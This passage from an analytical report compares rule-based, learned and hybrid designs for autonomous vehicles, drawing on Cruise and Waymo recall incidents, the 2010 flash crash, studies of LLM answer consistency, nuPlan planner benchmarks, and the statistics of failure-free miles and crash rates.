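Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. Koopman reads the calculations in the same analysis as showing that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Whether the car could have stopped in time depends heavily on how fast its brakes respond. Stopping from 18.4 mph within 21.5 feet requires an average deceleration of about 0.5 g if the brakes act instantly, 0.7 g if they take 0.2 s to respond, and more than 1 g (close to the limit for ordinary tyres) if they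 take 0.4 s.

The dragging is less debatable. Exponent itself wrote that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over by then.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited for remote staff to approve the move, and suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced the design. Waiting would have been reasonable, because collisions are too rare to overload remote staff as the San Francisco power cut did, and checking whether someone is under the car is worth blocking traffic for a few minutes.

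Cruise recalled 950 systems and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was in the same circumstances. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that, with the old software, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Waymo's present fleet drives four million miles a week, so it would cover 10 million miles in about two and a half weeks and 100 million in about six months.

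### A flooded road

Waymo's flood recall exposed a different weakness. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit reached a flooded section on April 20, 2026. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in.

The world model contained the hazard, so better detection alone would not have kept the car out of the water. Marron and colleagues recommend slowing down as one general reaction to situations a machine does not understand. Slowing down helps with many hazards because it gives the car more time and makes any impact gentler, but it does not make deep water passable.

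The recall report describes the defect as slowing without stopping on higher-speed roads, and its field for the cause is blank. One possible explanation is that the software required more certainty before stopping on these roads because a vehicle that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind.

On the day of the incident, Waymo restricted where and when all 3,791 affected systems could drive, using weather-related controls and map changes. This interim remedy kept the cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely, but it did not change how a car responds to water. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

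The protection formula in F3269 helps distinguish Waymo's failure from Cruise's. Waymo's car detected the danger but did not respond in a way that removed it. Cruise's car detected a collision and had a suitable response available, the emergency stop, but its software selected another response. An engineer who checked only that the car had a monitor and a working response could have counted the Cruise collision as a protected situation.

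### The case for hybrid designs

*Creating a Foundation for Next-Generation Autonomous Systems* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2021) distinguishes two ways to build software. In the model-based approach, engineers thoroughly describe the problem and the behaviour they want. In the data-driven approach, the behaviour comes from examples, as in a neural network.

Sifakis and Harel argue that neither approach is enough for a machine such as a driverless car. Public roads are too complex and unpredictable for a complete written model, and nobody has a rigorous way to validate a network that does all the driving. They recommend a hybrid, such as one that combines learned perception with model-based decisions. For hazards that are hard to predict, they favour monitors that work during operation.

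They argue for monitors because so many things can go wrong. Traditional safety engineering identifies each hazard in advance and designs a response to it. One list they cite has 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and hazards can also combine. A monitor instead checks a few essential properties, such as a minimum distance to other objects, whatever the hazard. For example, the wheel-speed check in the Cruise car limited the harm in a situation that its designers had almost certainly not considered.

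But a monitor protects only against hazards that engineers can specify and the machine can sense. Engineers can easily write the rule "Do not move while a person may be under the car", but Cruise's software could not reliably detect whether anyone was there. A limit on water depth has the same problem, because cameras and lidar cannot readily measure the depth of muddy water.

A combined design is also limited by whichever component makes the final decision. If that component is a simple monitor, the machine cannot make exceptions the monitor cannot represent, however well its other components reason. If it is a learned model, proofs about the other components do not cover what the model allows. Dividing authority between physical limits and rules reduces the problem, but the physical checks still depend on learned perception to locate objects.

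A monitor inside one machine can also miss a failure that involves several machines. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four driverless cars that meet at a four-way stop. Each follows the right-of-way rule and waits for another, so none moves. No car has broken a rule or come too close to anything, so a monitor that checks only for these problems would not raise an alarm.

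## How predictable each design is

Anyone who knew the right-of-way rule could have predicted that each of the four cars at the intersection would wait for another, but they would have needed a further step to see that none would ever move. Predicting what a machine will do therefore depends on more than how strictly it follows its program.

### Determinism, predictability and legibility

A system is deterministic if the same input always produces the same output. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, emphasises that determinism is a property of models, not of physical systems, and that it depends on how one defines the input. A car's planner, for example, may always produce the same plan from the same list of objects, positions and speeds. If the input is the street itself, the car is not deterministic, because its sensors give slightly different readings of the same scene each time.

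Predictability depends on both the machine and what an outside observer knows. A controller that randomly varies its braking by 1 percent is not deterministic, but anyone can predict that it will stop the car before a wall.

Legibility is how easily an observer can work out a machine's goal from the way it moves. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, contrasted it with a narrow kind of predictability, which is how closely the robot's motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects. Suppose a robot arm reaches for the right-hand of two cups standing close together. An observer who knows the goal expects a straight path, but if the arm takes that path, an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell at first which cup it is heading for. If the arm swings out to the right, its path is less expected but its goal is clear sooner.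 The team's experiments confirmed that the two qualities can conflict.

Exaggerating a robot's movement can make its intent clearer, but Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Generating Legible Motion* that beyond a certain limit, exaggeration confused novice observers and made them less confident about what the robot intended. Legible motion can help a pedestrian watching a car slow down, but a fire chief planning for next week's parade needs to predict what the car will do before it moves.

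### A deterministic car at an amber light

Suppose a car's rule at amber lights is to stop if braking at 3 m/s² will stop it before the line, and otherwise to drive on. At 15 m/s, with brakes that take 0.2 s to respond, the car needs 3 + 225/6 = 40.5 m to stop.

The car stops if the light changes when it is 40.6 m from the line, but drives on if the light changes when it is 40.4 m away. In the second case, it is nearly 38 m past the line just over five seconds after the change. The car covers the 20 cm between these two positions in about a seventy-fifth of a second.

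A bystander who knows the rule but can judge distance only to within 2 m will be unsure what the car will do if the light changes when it is between 38.5 and 42.5 m away. If the light is equally likely to change at any point in the car's last 100 m, this happens in 4 percent of cases.

A bystander's forecasts may be accurate enough for one decision, but errors accumulate when each decision leads to the next. If the errors are independent, a bystander who forecasts each decision with 96 percent accuracy will get all 20 decisions in a sequence right only 44 percent of the time. Some machines also spend a long time close to a threshold, as the rescue robot did when it kept switching between two robots in danger.

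### The flash crash of 2010

A single reactive controller is usually easy to predict because it has little or no memory. If engineers have proved that it stays within an invariant set, an outsider also knows which states it will never reach. Prediction becomes much harder when one controller's output is another's input.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators for futures and shares, published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are futures on the S&P 500 share index. Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the value of outstanding orders to buy the contracts had fallen by 55 percent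 since the morning.

The program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Heavy trading usually means that many people want to buy, so this rule looks cautious. But high-frequency trading programs, which buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts it sold. As a group, they rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts, so they soon began to sell, often to one another. Each resale added to the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

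Suppose investors trade 10,000 contracts a minute, so the program, which sells 9% of the volume, sells 900. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 40,000 a minute, it sells 3,600, although no additional investor wants to buy. On the day, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings.

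The price of the E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and then began to rise.

Fallbacks made matters worse in the market for individual shares. Many firms had set their trading systems to pause after sudden price movements so that staff could check for bad data. Each pause was sensible for the firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers for some shares. Orders to sell at any price were then filled at placeholder bids as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from prices a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled them.

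In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined trading records for individual accounts. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but worsened it by taking the last buy orders at each price before slower traders could. The official account drew partly on an early version of this analysis, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

Anyone who knew the fund's rule could calculate its sales from the volume, but the volume depended on the rules of many other programs, which their owners had not published. The market's calm on most other days would also have been a poor basis for predicting the sales. The same fund company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, whereas its program in the crash took 20 minutes.

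### Published rules and hidden beliefs

An outsider cannot fully predict what a rule-based machine will do, even if its makers publish the rules, because the machine applies them to its world model, which the outsider cannot inspect.

Suppose a car's published rule is to stop if a pedestrian has at least a 20 percent chance of stepping into its path. A man is standing at the kerb, looking at his phone. The car's prediction software estimates a 15 percent chance that he will step out, so the car drives on. After an update, the software estimates a 25 percent chance, and the car stops. The rule hasn't changed, but a bystander who has memorised it cannot tell whether the car will stop, because that depends on the software's estimate. A change in prediction software also led to Waymo's school bus recall, although that change made the cars less cautious.

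Software updates can also make an outsider's experience out of date. A cyclist who has ridden among driverless cars for a year may have learned how much room they leave. A new release can change that distance across the whole fleet within days, whereas a city's human drivers do not all change their habits at once.

The makers are better able to predict what the car will do. If the planner is deterministic and the car records its world model, engineers can rerun old scenes with new software and list every case in which the car would now act differently. A regulator could ask for this list before approving a release. The list would cover only situations the fleet had already met, and it would not show how other road users would have reacted to the new behaviour.

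Explicitly ranked principles are similar in this respect. Anyone with the ranking and the list of possible landing sites can work out by hand where the low-fuel aircraft will land. An outsider can't predict this from the ranking alone, because the choice also depends on which sites the planner finds and which violations it expects at each.

### How much learned models vary

A language model can make different decisions when given the same input. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on 15 models the same web research and airline customer service tasks five times each. Where possible, they set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to zero. At this setting the model always picks the most probable token, so in principle the same input should always produce the same output.

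In practice, a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Computers round off numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and on a shared server the order may depend on how many other requests are being processed. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one the model picks, and that token then influences all the later ones. A machine that runs the model on its own computer could avoid much of this variation, but its sensor readings would still differ from one run to the next.

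Rabanser and colleagues scored the consistency of each task as

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. One that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and three out of five gives only 0.04. Consistency was low for all the models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but took them in different orders. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

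Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the models' overall reliability improved much less than their accuracy. But their stated confidence became a better guide to how often they would succeed, which could help an operator decide when to check their work.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, reworded factual and mathematical questions without changing their meaning and put them to 13 models. Overall accuracy usually changed little, but in the worst cases more than 23 percent of answers switched between right and wrong. For example, if a model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and rewording makes 12 right answers wrong and 12 wrong answers right, its score is still 80 although 24 answers have changed. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that 15 to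 30 percent of questions received at least two different answers when researchers reworded them.

Moral decisions seem to be more stable. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five leading models gave the same verdict on both versions of a reworded scenario 90 to 100 percent of the time. The study used only ten pairs of scenarios, so the true rates could be considerably lower. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models' choices after rewording 262 questions about whether to attend first to a living being or to an object. That result concerns the overall share of choices, so individual answers could have switched in both directions and cancelled out.

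The models' moral verdicts sometimes changed with details that should not matter. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* also tested ten scenarios in three versions that differed only in the demographic details of the people involved. GPT-5.5's verdict varied between versions in two of the ten scenarios when it answered immediately and in one when it reasoned first. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict varied in three scenarios without reasoning and in one with it.

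Driving models can also ignore details that do matter. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) asked six small, freely available vision-language models yes-or-no questions about road scenes, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights. The models usually gave the same answer when the researchers reworded a question, but did little better than chance on questions containing a negative. The researchers also created foggy, rainy and snowy versions of clear scenes, and the models often gave the same answer whatever the weather.

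One model, SmolVLM, was right 85.8 percent of the time when the correct answer was no, but only 43.8 percent of the time when it was yes. Someone could predict its answers fairly well by always guessing no, so a model can be predictable because its answers depend too little on what is on the road. Companies that build driverless cars train larger models specifically for driving, and these may do better. But *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) also found that models used as driving assistants could give different responses to identical or nearly identical inputs.

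A changed answer matters more when a machine acts on it, because the action affects the situations that follow. *ICR-Drive* (2026) therefore tests reworded instructions in a driving simulator, where one misunderstanding can cause a wrong turn and then further errors.

### Whether shared principles help people predict

These measurements may understate how predictable learned models are to the people around them. A pedestrian who steps in front of a driverless taxi does not know its rules and expects it to act like a careful driver. A taxi that reasons from the principles of careful driving might meet that expectation more often than one that applies unfamiliar rules, even if its exact movements vary.

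The best test of this idea appears in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026). Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues assigned each of 1,250 people to one of 25 algorithms that ranked political posts on social media. Participants saw posts ranked by their algorithm, without an explanation, and practised with feedback. They then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

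The researchers expected people to predict an algorithm's ranking correctly if the idea behind it came readily to mind, formed a single concept, and meant to them what it meant in the algorithm's definition. When an algorithm met all three conditions, participants were right 85 percent of the time. Otherwise they were right 54 percent of the time, barely better than guessing. The algorithm's complexity made little difference. People could predict a ranking by writing quality, as scored by the language model GPT-4o, but not a ranking by the share of punctuation marks that were commas, which takes only a few lines of code to compute.

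The comma rule was hard to predict because nobody had told the participants about it. Participants who worked out their algorithm's rule predicted correctly 97.5 percent of the time, although nearly all of them had one of the easier algorithms. People who read a simple published rule might therefore find it at least as predictable as a shared principle.

People can also fail to predict a system that nominally follows a principle they share. Another algorithm used a less accurate model to rank posts by how caring they were, and participants predicted it poorly even though caring is a familiar idea. People and machines are most likely to apply a principle differently in unexpected conditions, where people often disagree among themselves. For example, people may agree that a car should protect life but disagree about whether it should swerve.

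People also tend to be too optimistic when they predict behavior from written principles. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants wrote instructions for a chatbot and predicted from them how strongly it would show traits such as empathy. Their predictions were partly right, but they overestimated desirable traits and underestimated undesirable ones.

Watching a system perform well can mislead people too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of how people judged what else a model could do after seeing some of its answers. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the tasks people chose for them, because the models' strengths did not follow the pattern people expected. Similarly, a passenger who has watched a robotaxi handle a hundred difficult junctions may trust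 it at a flooded one, as they might reasonably trust a human driver with the same record.

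## How much of the real world each design covers

Most kinds of strange event on the road, such as floods, are rare. A passenger who has watched a robotaxi handle a hundred difficult junctions has probably never seen it encounter a flood. But there are so many kinds of rare event that a large fleet encounters at least one every day.

### The long tail

Engineers call these rare events the long tail. On a plot of how often each kind of situation occurs, ordered from most to least common, the curve drops steeply and then stays just above zero for a long way.

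Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of strange event, and each happens once per 100 million miles. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites a Waymo estimate that an average person drives about 850,000 miles in a lifetime. That person would have less than a 1 percent chance of meeting any particular kind of event, but would meet some strange event about every 10,000 miles, or about 85 times in a lifetime. Waymo's fleet, which drives four million miles a week, would meet about 400 a week.

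Real events are not all equally rare, and engineers usually deal with the common ones first. Suppose there are a million kinds, and that the second most common happens half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Coverage then rises like this:

| Kinds handled, starting with the most common | Share of strange events covered (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 36 |
| 1,000 | 52 |
| 10,000 | 68 |
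| 100,000 | 84 |

Each additional 16 percentage points of coverage requires ten times as many kinds. If every kind takes about the same amount of work, each added point of coverage takes more work than the last.

Engineers also have to learn that a kind of event exists. A fleet that has driven 271 million miles has a 93 percent chance of having encountered a kind of event that happens once per 100 million miles, but only a 24 percent chance of having encountered one that happens once per billion miles.

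Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a method for estimating the chance that the next event will be of a new kind. That chance is roughly the share of past events that were the only one of their kind. If engineers have logged 500 strange events and 150 of them were one of a kind, the chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 30 percent.

A feedback loop needs no list of events, but it can do only one narrow task. A rule-based design needs a rule for each kind of event, unless one rule covers many. "Do not hit anything" applies to a ladder, a sofa or a horse, as long as the sensors detect it. Ranked principles can settle some conflicts that the designers did not list. A learned model may cope with a new scene that resembles its training data in the relevant ways, but nobody can say exactly which scenes those are.

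### Planners compared on recorded traffic

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that rule-based planners handled variety better than learned ones, contrary to what many researchers had expected. They tested the planners on nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving.

Each nuPlan test lasts 15 seconds and is scored from 0 to 100. In a closed-loop test, the planner controls the simulated car, so its errors affect what it faces next. The score is higher when the car makes progress, drives comfortably, stays within the speed limit and keeps a safe time gap from other vehicles. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score to zero. In an open-loop test, the recording continues unchanged whatever the planner does, and the score depends on how well the planner forecasts what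 the human driver did.

The simplest rule-based planner was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which was more than twenty years old. It follows the centre of its lane and sets its acceleration by the formula

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²),

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the target speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and s\* a safety margin. The engineer chooses the exponent δ and the maximum acceleration a. With a = 1 m/s², v₀ = 15 m/s, δ = 4 and s\* = 20 m, a car travelling at 10 m/s with a gap of 40 m accelerates at 0.55 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 15 m, the car brakes at 0.98 m/s². Dauner and colleagues call this planner rule-based, but the formula works much like the feedback loop in a cruise control.

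They extended it into a planner called PDM-Closed. This generates 15 candidate plans, combining five target speeds with three positions: on the centre line of the lane, or one metre to either side. It assumes that everyone else will carry on at the same speed, simulates four seconds of each plan, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. If even that plan leads to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. The results on 1,118 test scenes were:

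| Planner | Type | Closed loop, other cars react | Closed loop, other cars follow the recording | Open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 | 82 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 | 83 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 | 64 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 77 | 76 | 38 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 93 | 42 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Mixed | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Replay of the human driver | – | 80 | 94 | 100 |

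Most learned planners at the time were trained to forecast what a human driver would do next. They did this well, but small errors took the simulated car to positions that no human driver had occupied in the training data, where the planners made larger errors. A planner could therefore create unexpected conditions for itself even on an ordinary street. In one such scene, a planner began to extrapolate its own mistakes after half a second and eventually drove off the road.

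The mixed planner, PDM-Hybrid, won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 competitors, but its learned part had no effect on the driving. It adjusted the plan only beyond the first two seconds, and the simulator's controller used only those first two seconds. The learned part did improve the forecasts, which also counted in the challenge, but the win is not evidence that mixing improves driving.

*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the benchmark, also reports that rule-based planners led in closed-loop tests. It notes that the reacting traffic used a model similar to IDM, which may have given IDM an unfair advantage. That can't explain the whole result, because PDM-Closed led the best learned planner by 20 points even when the other cars followed their recorded paths.

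Other features of the test limit what it shows about coverage. The simulator gave every planner a perfect map and the exact position of every object, so no planner could fail by overlooking something. PDM-Closed also chose its plans with a formula that closely resembled the benchmark's scoring. The test recordings were new to the learned planners, but they came from 14 types of situation that were all represented in the training data.

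All of PDM-Closed's candidate plans stay within a metre of the centre of the chosen lane, so if cones close that lane, the best it can do is stop. A planner can therefore score 93 on ordinary traffic and still be unable to get past roadworks, which is why unusual scenes matter.

*Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (Hallgarten et al., 2024) tested this weakness with interPlan, a set of unusual scenes that includes construction zones. Neither the rule-based nor the learned planners could drive safely in these scenes. The planner that did best was a mixed one, in which a language model chose the manoeuvre and a rule-based program worked out the path.

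The rankings from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to current systems, because developers no longer rely only on copying human drivers. Nvidia, for example, trained Alpamayo-R1 partly by reinforcement learning. But the gains Nvidia reported were over another learned model, so they do not show whether learned planners now beat rule-based ones in unfamiliar scenes.

Waymo's system also combines different designs, using learned driving models and a separate validation layer. Its cars have driven far more miles on public roads than any benchmark contains, but statistics from that driving also have limits.

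### What failure-free miles can prove

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of failure. If failures happen independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none is e^(−rn). That chance falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3, so engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below

r = 3/n.

To show that a failure happens less than once per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without one. At four million miles a week, this takes about a year and a half. One failure raises the distance needed to about 474 million miles, and two raise it to about 630 million.

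American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles, so drawing conclusions about deaths requires data from distances on that scale. Waymo had driven 221 million miles without a human driver by March 2026, but said in an explanation published with its data that this was not yet enough to draw statistically significant conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

The bound applies only to the mix of conditions in which the fleet drove. Suppose a car fails once per million miles on freeways and never on city streets. If freeways make up 0.1 percent of the fleet's driving, 300 million miles include only 300,000 on freeways, and the chance of no failures is 74 percent. If none occurs, engineers would calculate that the car fails less than once per 100 million miles. If a fifth of the fleet's driving is later on freeways, the same car will fail about once every five million miles.

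A separate bound for each condition avoids this mistake but is much weaker. The 300,000 freeway miles alone would only show that the car fails less than once per 100,000 freeway miles.

Waymo's school bus failures began with one software release, so the miles its cars had driven on earlier versions could not have revealed them. If a company replaces its software every six weeks and drives four million miles a week, each version covers 24 million miles. Driving that distance without a failure shows only that the version fails less than once per eight million miles.

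The older miles still have some value because most of the software usually stays the same, but engineers need a separate argument that the change doesn't affect the failure in question before they can count them. Waymo pools all its software and hardware versions when it calculates its crash rates. It points out that studies of automatic emergency braking do the same, even across manufacturers, and that smaller groups would reduce statistical power. Pooling is reasonable for measuring how safe the service has been, but Waymo relies on its own testing and its safety case to decide whether a new version is ready.

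### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas: Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo (per million miles) | Human drivers (per million miles) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 |
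| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 |

Waymo's cars were involved in about 180 injury crashes, regardless of fault, while human drivers would have had more than 1,000 over the same distance. The improvement was greatest at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles instead of an expected 404. It was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169.

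Waymo's researchers adjusted the human crash rates for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raised the rate for injury crashes because people do not report all of them to the police. Without the second adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would still be about 74 percent lower.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, supports the overall result. Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles in four cities, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, counting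 all crashes that a person would normally report to the police.

The figures for single cities are less consistent. In the IIHS study, the rate of reportable crashes was 35 percent lower than for human drivers in San Francisco and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. In Waymo's data, San Francisco has the largest reduction in injury crashes, at 90 percent. The studies count different crashes over different periods, and Waymo's adjustment for location probably also contributes to the gap.

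Infobae reports an objection that comparing new, heavily equipped cars with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. An insurance-claims study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims.

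Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety expert, raised the separate objection that overall crash figures can serve as public relations and play down traffic jams, minor incidents and rare cases. Waymo's comparison could also leave out an event on a freeway in 2026, because it covers only surface streets. The company has driven too few freeway miles to analyse them separately.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

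Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Within six months, its cars were driving into construction zones.

Waymo's recall report, published by NHTSA, lists six incidents in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026 and five on April 19. In each, a car drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the cars more aware of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

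Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, said in CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* that there were construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

Waymo's safety board decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles, and the company filed the recall on June 17. In the filing, Waymo attributed the problem to the cars putting too much priority on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The first cause is a mistake in ranking hazards, which could make a car enter a closed lane to avoid a merging lorry. The second is a gap in the cars' model of the world. Waymo did not specify which cause applied to which incident.

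Waymo's new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be inside one. Waymo also improved its methods for finding planned closures and let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had entered one. It began installing the software on June 16, started returning cars to freeways on June 25 and finished the update by June 29.

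Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes. Its second recall filing, as AutoSpies describes it, lists eight incidents between October 1 and November 6, but does not show whether the problem began before October. On November 6, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to keep them away from closures. Three days later, three more cars drove through areas marked off with cones, according to Infobae (2026).

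Also on November 6, a Waymo car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic, and briefly used the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited this incident and one in which three cars entered a construction zone on U.S. Route 101. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department dated the second incident to November 5. According to Waymo's filing, three cars were in closed lanes on November 9, so there may have been two such incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

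On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every other market the same day. On November 19, along with the hand-signal recall, it filed the second freeway recall (26E086) for the same vehicles. The Straits Times reported that the company was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

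Roadworks are common, but they are part of the long tail because closures can look so different from one another. A closure can consist of a sign at a ramp, a line of cones that the wind has moved, or patrol cars spread across the road with no cones. The rule "Stay out of closed lanes" covers all of these, so the difficulty is in perception, where the car's software has to recognise each of them as a closure. Engineers who repair the software using past incidents can expect it to handle similar closures, but the next one may look different.

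### Why both records can be true

The closed-lane incidents do not contradict the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes, because they happened on freeways, which the comparison leaves out. They also caused no reported injuries, so they would not have counted as injury crashes even if the comparison had included freeways.

An average would also barely reflect a much worse outcome. If all 11 autumn incidents had injured somebody and Waymo had counted them, its total would have risen from about 180 injury crashes to about 190, and the reduction would have fallen from 82 to 81 percent. A road worker has good reason to care more about how the cars behave around cones than about their average over 271 million miles.

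The lack of collisions is weak evidence that the incidents were harmless. With only 11 incidents, the reasoning behind the 3/n bound rules out only a collision risk above about one in four per incident. Whether a car that drives into a closed lane hits anyone depends largely on where the workers are standing.

The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are more dangerous on freeways than human drivers, who drive into roadworks too. To compare the two, researchers would need to know how many closures the cars passed correctly and how often human drivers enter closures.

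### Narrowing the domain

When a company can't quickly repair a fault, it can exclude the conditions that trigger the fault from the operational design domain, which is often much faster than releasing new software. Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after the May incidents, while the software remedy took another four weeks to start reaching the cars. It tightened its weather limits just as quickly after the flooded-road incident in April.

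A narrower domain helps only if the company or the car can identify its limits. Waymo can look up planned closures in advance, but a crew may put out cones at short notice, and police can close a road in seconds. A car that fails to recognise a closure cannot avoid it, which may be why three cars entered closed lanes so soon after Waymo narrowed the conditions in which they could drive. The complete ban on freeway driving is much easier to enforce because freeways are fixed and marked on the map.

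The ban also removes many freeway miles that the cars could have driven safely. Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets, but some journeys have become much slower. A 24-kilometre trip takes 15 minutes at 96 km/h on a freeway and 45 minutes at 32 km/h on streets. On that route, each car can carry a third as many passengers in the same time, and some people will choose another way to travel.

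This can also make travel less safe. Human drivers have fewer crashes per mile on freeways than on city streets, so moving a journey to the streets may increase its risk. If passengers switch to cars with human drivers, they lose whatever safety advantage Waymo offers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers on city streets have about three more injury crashes per million miles than its cars do. This estimate would not hold in a flood or a severe storm, when both rates could be very different.

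Narrowing the domain can also make coverage look better than it is. If a car handles 99 percent of situations on streets and 90 percent on freeways, and half of its situations arise on each, its coverage is 94.5 percent. Restricting the car to streets raises its coverage to 99 percent, though it can handle nothing new. Anyone comparing two designs therefore has to state how wide a domain each serves.

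A car that stays off freeways collects no new evidence about them, but Waymo is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. It has not said how long its suspension will last. The DMV will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one in 1,000 closures, Waymo would need about 3,000 representative closures in a row without a mistake, all with the same software.

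## Verifying and certifying each design

Handling 3,000 closures without a mistake would show only how one version of the software copes with similar closures. A proof can also cover situations that no car has encountered, because engineers derive it from a description of the system rather than a sample of its behaviour. How much of the system they can verify this way depends on whether its decisions come from reactions, rules or principles.

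### Four methods and three layers

Model checking uses a program, called a model checker, to search every state a system can reach. Engineers give the program a description of the system's possible states and the steps between them, along with a property written in temporal logic. The program either confirms that the property always holds or prints a counterexample, a step-by-step path from the start to a violation.

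The search can become too large to finish. Suppose a system consults seven components in turn, and each can give one of four replies. One round allows 4⁷ = 16,384 combinations, and three rounds allow about 4.4 trillion. Many combinations lead to the same state, which the model checker needs to examine only once, but engineers still have to keep the description small. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this growth "state space explosion".

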